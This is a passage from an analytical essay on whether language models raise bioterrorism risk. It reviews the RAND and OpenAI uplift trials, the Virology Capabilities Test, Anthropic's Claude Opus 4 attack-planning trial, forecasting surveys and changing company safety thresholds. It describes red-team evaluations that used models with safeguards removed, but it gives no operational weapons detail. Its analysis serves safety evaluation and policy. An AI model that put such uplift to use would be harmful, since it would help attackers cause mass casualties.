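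The graders scored answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether they included the key steps) and completeness (whether they included the practical details needed to carry out those steps). They also scored innovation. GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and completeness by 0.82, and the students' by 0.25 and 0.41. People with GPT-4 were no faster or more inventive, and they found the tasks just as difficult. OpenAI described this as "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy and said that none of the differences was statistically significant.

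Part of the gain in completeness may have come from how people wrote their answers. OpenAI pointed out that a language model produces long, detailed answers, while someone searching the web doesn't always write down everything they find. Longer answers could also have raised accuracy, because they are more likely to mention a key step.

The gap between experts and students may mean that a person needs to know some biology to get much out of GPT-4, or only that the experts had a version that didn't refuse requests. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25, and OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the groups.

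OpenAI was surprised by how much the participants without GPT-4 could find. It wrote that step-by-step methods and troubleshooting advice were "already just a quick internet search away". Because bioterrorism is nonetheless very rare, the company thought that a lack of laboratory access and expertise was more likely to hold people back than a lack of information. The trial did not test either. A participant who scored 10 for a correct written answer might still have failed in the laboratory, as might RAND's planners.

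### The argument over significance

OpenAI's claim that nothing was significant depended on a statistical correction. OpenAI compared people with and without GPT-4 on five measures and five tasks, separately for experts and students, for a total of 50 comparisons. Even if GPT-4 had no effect, about two or three of the 50 would pass the usual 5% test by luck. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the 5% by the number of comparisons, so a result counted only if chance alone would produce it less than 0.1% of the time. None of OpenAI's results met that standard. But OpenAI said in a footnote that if it had tested only total accuracy, with no correction, the difference would have been significant.

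Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, argued in an online essay that the footnote contained the real result. The Bonferroni correction is meant for researchers who try many comparisons with no clear hypothesis and report whichever one is statistically significant. OpenAI had one obvious question, whether a language model makes people more accurate, and needed only one test to answer it. Marcus thought the company had probably made an honest mistake, but one that led it to understate the risk.

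He was right about the main test. Adding up each person's accuracy and comparing the totals is the natural way to answer the question, and OpenAI reported in a footnote what that would have shown. The result is still not especially strong, because OpenAI used one-sided tests, which check only for an improvement and reach significance more easily than tests that also allow for harm, as RAND's did.

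Two of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. Experts with GPT-4 did better than those without it on all five tasks, which he compared to five coins all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the five results aren't independent, because the same 50 experts did every task. If the group with GPT-4 happened to include better biologists, it would probably lead on all five. Marcus also noted that on one task four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score, against one of the 25 without it, and suggested that GPT-4 might have made success four times as likely. If GPT-4 made no difference and the same five people would have succeeded anyway, dividing the experts at random would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. Marcus also chose this comparison from ten, and the correction he objected to is meant to discourage that kind of selection.

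OpenAI set its threshold for concern at a score of 8 out of 10. Only a 10 meant that a participant had completed the task, but OpenAI reasoned that scores close to 10 were worrying too. On almost every task, more people reached 8 with GPT-4 than without it, though again the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI also tried other thresholds. A threshold of 7 gave similar results, while 9 and 10 showed little because hardly anyone scored that high, except on one task. Marcus called the threshold arbitrary and said that nobody knew how a score in an experiment related to danger in the world.

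OpenAI described the trial as a step towards a "tripwire", a test to show when a model had become dangerous, but acknowledged that it did not know how to set the level in advance. Without an agreed level, a gain of 0.88 points could not settle the dispute. OpenAI could call it mild and Marcus could call it sizeable, because neither had said beforehand what number would prove them wrong.

OpenAI also wrote that in this field a missed danger could do far more harm than a false alarm. This is a good argument against the correction it used, since a stricter standard reduces false alarms by allowing more misses. GPT-4 without refusals probably helped experts write somewhat better answers, but the trial was too small to show whether the ordinary version helped students.

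### What people made of the results

Many readers took the studies as good news. A newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI titled its summary *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* and called the added risk "negligible". Anders (2024), in *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, was closer to OpenAI's own words. A post on an AI risk forum was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, although the report had found a small, uncertain effect. The post's text was more careful, noting that the students had lacked the unrestricted model and that groups of 25 were too small to reveal small effects. Its author later added a note about Marcus's criticism.

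In March 2024, Matthew Walsh wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that both organisations might have overstated their results. RAND's announcement had said that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state group, although its study had tested only planning. OpenAI had written of uplift in creating a threat, although it had tested only whether people could find information. Walsh thought that with many more participants, the same differences in score could have been statistically significant. For RAND, this would mean that the model made plans slightly worse rather than better.

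Walsh was also interested in what the scores did not show. OpenAI's graders gave no accuracy marks for later steps if someone had missed an early one, so a person who made one mistake at the start could score about the same as a person who knew nothing. A model that helped with everything except the first step would have appeared useless. In RAND's study, two plans could get the same low score for different reasons, and a government would need to know those reasons to decide what to guard against. RAND refused to name the models it used, so nobody could compare the results with later ones.

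He also asked who should do this research. If AI companies pay for studies of their own models, people will suspect a conflict of interest, but independent researchers may not get access to models without guardrails. Each trial had one of these problems. RAND was independent but had only models with guardrails, while OpenAI had a model without them but was judging its own product. The trials were also not fully separate, because two of RAND's eight judges came from Gryphon Scientific, the firm that wrote and graded OpenAI's tasks.

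On 2 November 2023, the pseudonymous user freedomandutility shared 1a3orn's essay criticising the research on AI and bioterrorism with the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where people discuss how to do the most good. The post, *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* (freedomandutility, 2023), endorsed the essay's claims that academic research gave no strong evidence that existing models increase the risk and that policy papers were overconfident. It also asked for better experiments on future models. The post came out almost three months before the RAND and OpenAI trials, though its title can easily be mistaken for a verdict on them.

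People who replied treated the lack of evidence differently. One commenter thought it had been fair to make strong statements to draw attention to the risk, but said that people should "go back and revisit these assumptions" as the subject gained influence. Another thought the flawed study by Gopal and colleagues was enough to justify temporary regulation while researchers did better studies. A third guessed that current AI raised the danger by something like 20%, and found this unacceptable because the danger was already too high. Neither trial could have ruled out an effect that small, so someone who held this view in November could reasonably have still held it in February, but could not have cited either study as support.

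### Whether the warnings had meant later models

People who were worried about AI could answer that the trials had tested models from 2023, while the warnings concerned later ones. Marcus wrote that even if GPT-4 could not get a malicious expert all the way to a weapon, that would not show whether GPT-5 could. Christopher Mouton, who led the RAND study, similarly said, according to DailyAI, that future models might close the knowledge gap even though current ones had not.

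An answer like this, given after a disappointing result, looks like the ad hoc rescue of a theory that Popper criticized. Whether it was one depends on what the people giving the warnings had said before the result, and their earlier statements varied.

In July 2023, Amodei had told the Senate that existing models supplied the missing knowledge only "incompletely and unreliably", and placed the danger two to three years ahead. RAND's teams used their models in August and September 2023, and OpenAI tested a June 2023 version of GPT-4. A trial that found little help from the models of that summer was consistent with his description of them. It could not refute his forecast about 2025 and 2026, and his defenders could point this out without changing the forecast.

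The trials did not support his forecast either. Believers and sceptics would both have expected weak results from those models, and they disagreed about how fast the models would improve. Mouton and colleagues said they had not measured how far the models were from being useful to an attacker. Planning an attack might be only slightly too hard for the models, or so complicated that it would always be too hard for them. Giving the same tasks to each new generation of models would have helped to show which was true.

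Gopal and colleagues could give the same reply, but their warning about future models had no date, so they could repeat the reply in any later year. It is worth more from someone who has said when those models will arrive, because that person can use it only until then. After July 2026, Amodei could no longer use it to defend his original forecast.

The reply does not cover claims that others had made about existing models. Bengio had told the same Senate hearing that deliberate misuse was possible with existing systems. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4, published in spring 2023, had said that the model's information was most likely to be useful to people without formal scientific training, as Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) recalled in the Bulletin. In OpenAI's own trial, the experts gained more than the students. This result does not support the report's statement, but it does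 not refute it either, because the students' version of the model refused some questions.

RAND's null result should have made even Amodei's side a little less confident, particularly about the earliest dates. If RAND had found that models from 2023 already made attack plans much better, people would have cited it as proof that the danger was arriving early. OpenAI's result pointed the other way, at least for experts, so a fair reader of both would have ended up close to where they started.

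### The case for better threat models

By the autumn of 2024, sceptics were relying less on the two trials than on an argument about what a biological weapon requires. Lentzos and colleagues argued that information is only a small part of what is needed. Living organisms change and respond to how people handle them, so making a weapon takes a long process of trial and error. Lentzos and colleagues considered the skill to get through that process a greater barrier than obtaining the materials. If making such weapons were simple, they wrote, more states and terrorist groups would have managed it. That record is good evidence of how hard the work was before language models existed, but it can't show how much of the trial and error a good adviser would save.

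Lentzos and colleagues also forecast that AI "in its current configurations" was unlikely to increase the use of biological weapons in the next few years. This is a claim about outcomes, and its qualification works much like the proponents' reply about later models. If an attack happened with the help of a newer system, the forecast would not strictly have been wrong.

In December 2024, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues released the fullest sceptical assessment, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They reviewed the published research and concluded that current models posed no immediate risk and that the evidence did not support popular concerns about them. They also judged AI tools built for biology, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins, too unreliable to be much of a danger yet. Several of them worked for Cohere or Mistral, companies that sell language models, and others for universities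 and a research institute.

Peppin and colleagues found four studies of chatbots. The MIT exercise had no comparison with the internet, and RAND and OpenAI had found no statistically significant effect. The fourth study was Anthropic's test of its Claude 3 model. Anthropic said the test had shown "minor uplift" but did not fully report its methods or whether the result was significant. Gryphon Scientific had been involved in three of the four studies. Peppin and colleagues wrote that every study with an internet comparison had found a non-significant increase in risk. That claim goes beyond their own table, which lists the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear, and RAND had found a slight decrease. They did not discuss OpenAI's footnote.

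Skeptics inferred from these studies that publicly available models did not meaningfully increase the risk. Two small trials without a significant result are not enough to establish this, because they are also compatible with a moderate effect. The skeptics were more justified in saying that nobody had shown such an effect, and that people who wanted laws based on one should produce better evidence.

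Peppin and colleagues made a more lasting contribution by asking for better threat models, which describe who might do harm, by what steps, and where AI would change their chances. They described a chain from a person's intention, through an idea and the making of a living agent, to its release, and had found no study that connected better access to information with success at any later step. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide had the necessary skills and access to materials. They recommended that researchers study the whole chain, with proper controls and in realistic conditions.

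Some invented figures show why the chain matters. Suppose an attacker has a 40% chance of getting the information right and then a 1% chance of succeeding in the laboratory, for a total chance of 0.4%. If AI raises the first figure to 80% and doesn't change the second, the total becomes 0.8%. A sceptic can say that the attacker will still almost certainly fail, a proponent can say that AI has doubled the danger, and both are right. But if the attacker already had a 95% chance of getting the information from the internet, as OpenAI's remarks about easy searching might suggest, even perfect advice would raise the total only from 0.95% to 1%. And if AI can also help with mistakes in the laboratory, the chance of success there rises too, and a study of information alone will have missed the larger part of the effect.

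The argument for studying the whole chain therefore weakens the sceptics' own evidence. If information is only an early step, a trial that finds no uplift in information can't show that AI makes no difference later. To test that, researchers would have to watch people do laboratory work with and without a model. The first large trial of that kind began in 2025.

The models improved in the meantime. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some successors to its o3 model to reach the company's high-risk level for biology. That year, RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, by different authors, Brent and McKelvey (2025).

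## Benchmarks and company trials in 2025, when the predicted period began

The period that Amodei had described to the Senate began in July 2025. Evidence from the months just before it gave the warnings more support. AI models outscored specialists on a test of practical virology, and people planning a mock biological attack scored far higher with Anthropic's newest model than with the internet alone. Neither study involved laboratory work, so the results are better evidence of what models know, and how well people can plan with them, than of what anyone could make.

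### The Virology Capabilities Test

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio released the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025 with the Center for AI Safety and academics in the United States and Brazil. The test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing AI models. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary on the results, 57 virologists helped develop its 322 multiple-choice questions. Many came from problems the virologists had met in their own experiments, and many include images.

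Seth Donoughe, a SecureBio scientist, described a typical question in Chow's TIME article, *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*. Someone growing a virus under certain conditions has run into a problem and wants to know the most likely cause. The test's makers wanted questions that a search engine could not answer, including some about unpublished knowledge that researchers usually learn from senior colleagues. They left out openly hazardous material.

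OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a company report on the testing of a new model, explains that four to ten statements follow each question. A model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Random guessing would succeed about once in 16 tries with four statements and about once in a thousand with ten.

For comparison, 36 virologists took the test with access to the internet. Each answered questions from their own speciality that they had not written or reviewed, and on average they got 22.1% right. OpenAI's o3 got 43.8%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 37.6%. On the questions matched to each expert's speciality, o3 outscored 94% of them, according to the online post *AI and biological risk*, which would be all but two of the 36. (The commentary in AI Frontiers put o3 in the 95th percentile.)

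The strict scoring probably makes the gap look larger than it is. Suppose every question had seven statements, each judged separately. Someone who was right about 80% of the statements would get every statement right on 21% of the questions, and someone who was right about 89% would do so on 44%. So o3 may have been only somewhat better than the average virologist at judging single statements, though it was better even on questions in the virologists' own areas of expertise.

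The test also gave outsiders a trend they could check, which Anthropic had not done in 2023. GPT-4o, from 2024, beat 53% of the experts, and OpenAI's later o1 beat 89%. The score of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 26.9% to 33.6% between its June and October 2024 versions.

Amodei had warned that AI might soon supply knowledge that people could not find on Google or in textbooks. The virology test comes close to measuring this directly, because experts with a search engine did badly on it. o3's result supports his warning, but it does not show that AI could supply "all" the missing pieces, as he had said it might, because o3 got more than half the questions wrong.

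The result is weaker evidence about whether more people could do virology with a model's help. The test does not measure uplift, because no novice used a model to attempt a task. The virologists who averaged 22% can presumably all do virology, so answering these questions correctly can't be what separates people who can do the work from people who can't. The test also leaves out what virologists can do when an experiment fails, such as trying something else, looking at the cells again or asking a colleague.

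The commentary in AI Frontiers argued that models with a virologist's skills increase the risk "by orders of magnitude", because skills once limited to a few hundred people from the top virology programmes could now reach hundreds of millions. This ignores the difference between having access to a good adviser and having the skill oneself. Donoughe was more restrained and told Chow that the results made him a "little nervous".

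### Anthropic's trial of attack planning

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Its system card described a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten participants up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a version of Claude without its safeguards. Staff at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed marking scheme, which Anthropic did not publish.

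The control group scored 25% on average, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. People with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, scored 42%, or 1.70 times the control group's score. The ratio for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was 1.53 when Deloitte applied its updated marking scheme to the previous round of testing. Every participant's plan, with or without AI, contained critical failures.

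This effect was much larger than those RAND and OpenAI had found in their 2024 trials, and closer to what Amodei had described. Participants used a leading model without its safeguards, and Anthropic compared them with people who had internet access. But the participants only wrote plans, and Anthropic called text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real attacks, which also require practical skill, materials and persistence.

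The ratio is very uncertain because so few people took part. Anthropic gave a margin of plus or minus 13 points for both the control group's 25% and the Opus group's 63%. The ratio would be 1.3 if the control group's true score were at the top of its range and the Opus group's at the bottom, and 6.3 in the opposite case. If the margins are 95% confidence intervals, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 38 points. If they are standard errors, which are about half as wide as such intervals, the gap is barely statistically significant.

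Anthropic had set 2.8 as the highest ratio at which it considered the risk acceptable. It expected "significant additional risk" at a ratio of 5 or above, or if the score rose by 0.8 (80 percentage points). The result of 2.53 was below 2.8, but Anthropic decided it was close enough that it could not rule out a dangerous ability, and it released the model with stronger safeguards as a precaution.

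The upper level made little sense for this trial. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (June 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, pointed out that five times the control group's 25% is 125%. They allowed that scores might be able to exceed 100%, since Anthropic had not given their range. If 100% was the maximum, the alternative test, a rise of 80 points, was also impossible to meet because it required a score of 105%. Either test could have been met only if the control group had scored 20% or less. The upper level therefore failed Popper's standard, because even a model that wrote flawless plans for everyone would have stayed below it. Only the lower level, equivalent to a score of 70%, could have affected the decision.

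Anthropic's other tests of Claude Opus 4 had mixed results. On one long virology task, which it did by itself, the model scored 0.83, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as a sign of danger. It scored 0.72 on another. Deloitte's specialists found that the model substantially increased the risk at some steps of acquiring a weapon but still made errors that would stop many people from succeeding. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than its predecessor and well below the 27 that would have worried Anthropic. The company considered those grades unreliable because people had marked the answers by hand.

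Outsiders had to trust Anthropic about most of this, and the company had reasons to want either result. As Ho and Berg noted, a company can save itself trouble by finding little danger in its own product. But a large effect would help confirm a well-known prediction by Anthropic's chief executive. Most of its competitors gave outsiders nothing similar to examine. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies and listed a trial of this kind only for Anthropic, although Meta had earlier run one for its Llama 3 model.

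### Forecasts that were too slow

A survey published in 2025 shows how quickly AI's virology scores had exceeded expectations. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%. In one scenario, where AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test by early 2026, it rose to 1.5%. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

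The 0.3% was an overall forecast that already allowed for AI improving, although people often describe the two figures as the risk without AI and the risk with it. The experts therefore thought AI was unlikely to match the virologists by early 2026. A 20% chance of a 1.5% risk already accounts for the whole 0.3%, so anyone who held both figures could have put the chance of this at 20% at most.

Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio to test five teams of virologists, and found that o3 matched the best team in April 2025, within months of the survey. On this measure the forecasters were at least five years too slow, and Amodei's timetable looked much more accurate. Another ability on the list, answering long written questions about creating biological threats, had probably arrived too. But in a later survey about a laboratory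 trial, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, participants expected AI to help more than the trial found it did.

By their own earlier answers, the experts should have raised their estimates roughly fivefold once AI passed the test. An expert might instead have good reason to decide that the test meant less than it had seemed to. In the winter of 2024, the experts may have taken "AI that matches a top team of virologists" to mean a system that was also good at many other things, as it might well have been if it had arrived in 2031. But an expert who made the test a milestone and dropped it once a model passed would be doing what critics accuse the people behind the warnings of doing.

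Another answer in the survey suggests that the 1.5% is a rough estimate. The experts' median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. That is lower than the figure for passing a multiple-choice test, a far less dangerous ability. Median answers from 46 people are noisy, and participants may have found it hard to tell such small probabilities apart.

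The experts' estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies kept their most capable models' weights private and made the models hard to jailbreak, and if the law required firms selling synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. Like Amodei in his written testimony, the experts treated the danger as dependent on safeguards.

### Why good scores leave the main question open

Ho and Berg examined whether eight AI companies' biological tests showed that language models could help amateurs make weapons. They concluded that the tests were not strong evidence of this, but that Anthropic had still been largely right to take precautions.

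They argue that a model that does badly on a test of basic biological knowledge is probably little use to an attacker, while one that does well might be very useful or might fail at everything the test left out. By mid-2025 the leading models were doing well on nearly all the published tests, so the results were no longer informative. Sceptics could no longer cite low scores as reassurance, and people who were worried could no longer name a result on these tests that might prove them wrong.

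Ho and Berg thought the Virology Capabilities Test was much more informative than the other two published tests in common use. One of those, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, often resembled a science quiz. The other, LAB-Bench, included questions that required models to find errors researchers had added to published laboratory methods, although a real attacker could look up the correct version.

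None of these tests fully addressed sceptics' objections that laboratory work depends on physical skill and that an attacker needs a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up unnoticed. Ho and Berg took both objections seriously but doubted that they were decisive. They argued that experts discussing the dangers of synthetic viruses do not usually treat manual skill as much more important than other obstacles, and that models had just done well on questions about the kinds of tacit knowledge that can be put into words. They added that quite a lot of people already have access to suitable laboratories.

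They argued for precautions on the grounds that nobody could rule the danger out. One can accept this argument while doubting that the danger is real, much as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. The argument does not support Amodei's forecast, and a company that takes precautions because of it has not confirmed the forecast. It also leaves unclear when the precautions could end, unless someone runs a test that distinguishes dangerous models from harmless ones.

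Ho and Berg thought that studies of physical laboratory work would come closest to measuring how much AI helps an attacker, but warned that these might mislead. Such a study could exaggerate the help from AI if the task was too simple, or if the organisers supplied equipment that an attacker would have to find. It could understate the help if it was too short, or if volunteers were less determined than real attackers. Ho and Berg published these cautions in June 2025, so anyone who repeated them after a disappointing trial could show that they were not new.

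### From a test result to the risk of an attack

Even with a perfect measurement of uplift, a government would not know how worried to be. In late 2024 Peppin and colleagues had asked for threat models that covered the whole chain from intention to release. Righetti (2025) built such a model in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* for a single kind of attack, in which one person or a very small group makes a virus and starts an epidemic. Luca Righetti works at GovAI, the research organisation whose paper on open models 1a3orn had criticised in 2023.

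For each of three groups, he multiplied estimates of the number of people in it, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share of those who would get past the police and other defences, how many would try in a given year, and how often an attack would grow into an epidemic. The groups were people with doctorates in laboratory biology; graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics; and everybody else with the resources to try.

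He then changed the figures to represent an AI system that had passed two tests. In a randomised trial, the system would have to enable an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. It would also have to help people write attack plans that a panel like RAND's judged satisfactory. No plan in RAND's own study had met that standard.

For example, Righetti put the number of graduates at about 20 million. Without further help from AI, about 1% of them, or 200,000, could make such a virus, and about a third of those, or 67,000, would get past the defences. If 0.03 per million of that last group tried each year, there would be 0.002 attempts a year, or one every 500 years. One attack in five would become an epidemic, so the yearly risk of an epidemic would be 0.04%.

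With AI, 11% of the graduates could make the virus, or 2.2 million people, of whom about 730,000 would get past the defences. Righetti also assumed that twice as many in every million would try. That makes 0.044 attempts a year and a yearly risk of 0.88%, which is 22 times as high. Elevenfold comes from the additional skill and a further doubling from the additional attempts. The same calculation for each group gives these results:

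| Group | Yearly risk of an epidemic, baseline | With AI past both tests |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorates in laboratory biology | 0.12% | 0.24% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 0.04% | 0.88% |
| Others | 0.01% | 0.27% |
| Total | 0.17% | 1.4% |

Righetti reported slightly lower totals, 0.15% and 1.0%, probably because he ran simulations over a range of values for each estimate. He calculated that the increase would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Most of the risk comes from the small group with doctorates before AI, but nearly two-thirds comes from graduates afterwards. It therefore matters a great deal whom Amodei meant by a "range of actors", which he did not define.

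Righetti's estimate of the risk with AI is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%. The low end equals his central estimate for the risk without AI. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work put the increase at 0.1% to 0.6%. The number of people who would try is especially hard to estimate because such attacks have been so rare, and if his estimate of that number is ten times too high, so is his result. Righetti's figures are close to those in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, but the institute helped him run a forecasting survey of his own, which makes the agreement weaker evidence that the figures are right.

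The method's most useful feature is that it sets in advance which result would matter, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of graduates who can make influenza. A good trial could find a rise larger or smaller than that. None of the studies of early 2025 measured anything comparable. A score on the virology test can't be converted into a share of graduates, and in a group of ten, like Anthropic's, 10 percentage points is one person. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 11%, a trial would need about a hundred people in each group.

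### Where the scores stood in late 2026

Models kept improving on the virology test, though more slowly than on many other benchmarks. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026, and it scored 52.0%, higher than any human expert who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model to have beaten all the experts. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited group in June, scored about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. One of the best available models was therefore still giving incomplete or wrong answers to nearly half the questions just before Amodei's period ended in July 2026.

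GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% in September 2026. OpenAI also reported a score of 63.1%, which counts every refusal as correct because a model that declines to answer may well know the answer. The higher score is therefore an upper limit on what the model knows. On a private set of questions about tacit knowledge, the same adjustment raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, moving it from below the expert standard of 80% to above it.

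Astra did worse when it had to write its own answers. In 2025 the commentary in AI Frontiers had reported that o3 scored 78% on ProtocolQA, the part of LAB-Bench about finding errors in laboratory methods, while experts scored 79%. OpenAI rewrote 108 of those multiple-choice questions to require short written answers. Astra, a much newer model, got 41% of them right, or 45% with refusals counted as successes. OpenAI's standard was 54%, from the upper end of the scores of 19 scientists with doctorates. Choosing among suggested explanations is evidently easier than thinking of the right one, and someone with a failed experiment has no list to choose from. The virology test also supplies the possible answers, so its scores may overstate how much a model would help in the laboratory.

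SecureBio has become less interested in whether models know biology. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) wrote in *SecureBio AI* that its tests were shifting towards measuring whether a model "meaningfully" expands people's ability to do harm. Developers still use the virology test, sometimes in a modified form. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, covers only the questions without images, on which experts averaged 21.1%, and describes the test as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack. OpenAI treated Astra as potentially able to help novices create known biological threats, but added that studies of people doing laboratory work might change that assessment.

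## How dates and company thresholds were restated from 2023 to 2026

After the Senate hearing, Amodei mostly forecast when Anthropic's models would need stronger safeguards instead, so judging his date depended on how the company defined a dangerous model. Anthropic changed that definition several times between 2023 and 2026, and OpenAI changed its own. Both companies also changed how sure they had to be before acting.

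### What Amodei said after the hearing

Anthropic (2023) published its first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, eight weeks after the hearing. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed Claude 2, then its best model, at ASL-2. Models at this level might supply some information about weapons that people could not easily find elsewhere, but too unreliably to add much danger. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of a catastrophe.

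This description of existing models matched Amodei's testimony, but the timetable was shorter. Anthropic wrote that its ASL-3 commitments "may become relevant in the next year or two", meaning by September 2025, and saw a real risk that the next generation of models would already qualify as ASL-3. That generation didn't qualify; Ho and Berg note that Claude 3 Opus stayed below even Anthropic's most conservative thresholds for biology. The shorter timetable is consistent with the testimony, since a model could raise the risk substantially without supplying "all" the missing pieces.

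Amodei gave similar dates in interviews. In April 2024 he told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that a model could easily reach ASL-3 that year or the next. In November 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that reaching ASL-3 in 2025 would not surprise him at all, but that taking until 2030 would surprise him very much. He added that progress had kept up with his 2023 Senate testimony, which warned of serious biological risks within two to three years. In February 2025 he narrowed his estimate, telling the podcast Hard Fork that there was a substantial chance of a model reaching ASL-3 within about three to six months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards that May.

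These forecasts look accurate, but Amodei was predicting a decision he would help to make. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force that May, the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer made the final judgement about whether a model was safely below a threshold. The decision shows that Amodei meant what he said, but readers would still need separate evidence of how much risk the model posed.

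In January 2026, six months before the 2023 window closed, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that "powerful AI", his term for systems that would outdo Nobel Prize winners, could be "as little as 1–2 years away" but could also be considerably further off. He presented this as a restatement of his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which had given 2026 as the earliest date. One to two years from January 2026 is 2027 or 2028, so the earliest date was now about a year later. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) said Amodei had a "strong belief" that the world would face such systems within a year or two, but also quoted his caveat that continued progress was "not certain".

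Those dates were for AI in general, and Amodei gave no new date for biology, the danger that worried him most. He wrote that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested that models might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in some relevant areas. He thought models were probably approaching the ability, without safeguards, to guide someone with a science or engineering degree outside biology through the whole process of producing a weapon. He also recalled that sceptics in 2023 had said everything was available on Google and had since retreated to other objections, but he did not compare their claim with his own forecast from that year.

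This claim is more specific than the one he made to the Senate. It replaces the undefined "range of actors" with a person who has a particular education, and it covers the whole process rather than just the missing steps. It also restores the condition about safeguards, which he had left out of his spoken statement. However, the claim is weaker on timing. Amodei did not withdraw the old date or hold himself to it, and "approaching" has no deadline. If models had still not reached that point in July 2026, this sentence would not have been wrong, although the 2023 forecast probably would have been.

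The doubling or tripling probably comes from the 2.53-fold result in Anthropic's trial of attack planning. The trial scored written plans rather than measuring their probability of success, so a plan that scores twice as high may still fail every time.

### OpenAI's path to "High"

OpenAI gave no date as definite as Amodei's. In January 2024 it found "at most a mild uplift" from GPT-4 and suspected that laboratory access and expertise were bigger obstacles than information. Its view was much the same in September 2024, when it released its first o1 models. It rated them "medium" because it judged that they could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It thought they could not enable non-experts to make one, because that took hands-on laboratory skills the models could not replace.

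Five months later, in February 2025, OpenAI released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. It wrote then that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to reach that point in the near future. In June it said the same of the successors to its o3 model. On 17 July 2025 it classed ChatGPT agent, which can carry out long tasks with a web browser and other software, as "High" for biology and chemistry. OpenAI described the classification as a precaution and acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

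The models had certainly improved between September 2024 and July 2025. But OpenAI's earlier reason for reassurance concerned hands-on laboratory skill, which its tests of ChatGPT agent, mostly written questions and the judgements of expert testers, did not measure. OpenAI had also changed its standard of evidence. In 2024 it kept its rating at medium because it saw no sign that models enabled novices, but in 2025 a lack of definitive evidence was no longer enough to keep a model below High. Readers who treat the two ratings as measurements on the same scale will therefore overestimate how much OpenAI had learned about novices.

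OpenAI's warnings of February and June came true quickly, though OpenAI, like Amodei, was judging its own forecasts. The warnings usefully told customers and governments what the company was about to do, but they are much weaker evidence about what novices could do.

### How the thresholds changed

Both companies tied their safeguards to capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that they set in advance. Anthropic described its approach as a series of "if-then" commitments to apply stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level, so a vaguely defined level would make the commitment unclear.

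Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) changed the main biological wording, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) added a second threshold, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) rewrote both. Anthropic revised the higher threshold again in May 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps that text. The company's system cards call the two current thresholds CB-1 and CB-2, where CB stands for "chemical and biological". OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025.

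| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the AI system must do | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 (ASL-3) | Anyone, but probably non-state attackers first | Substantially increase the risk of a deliberate catastrophe | Search engines and textbooks of 2023 |
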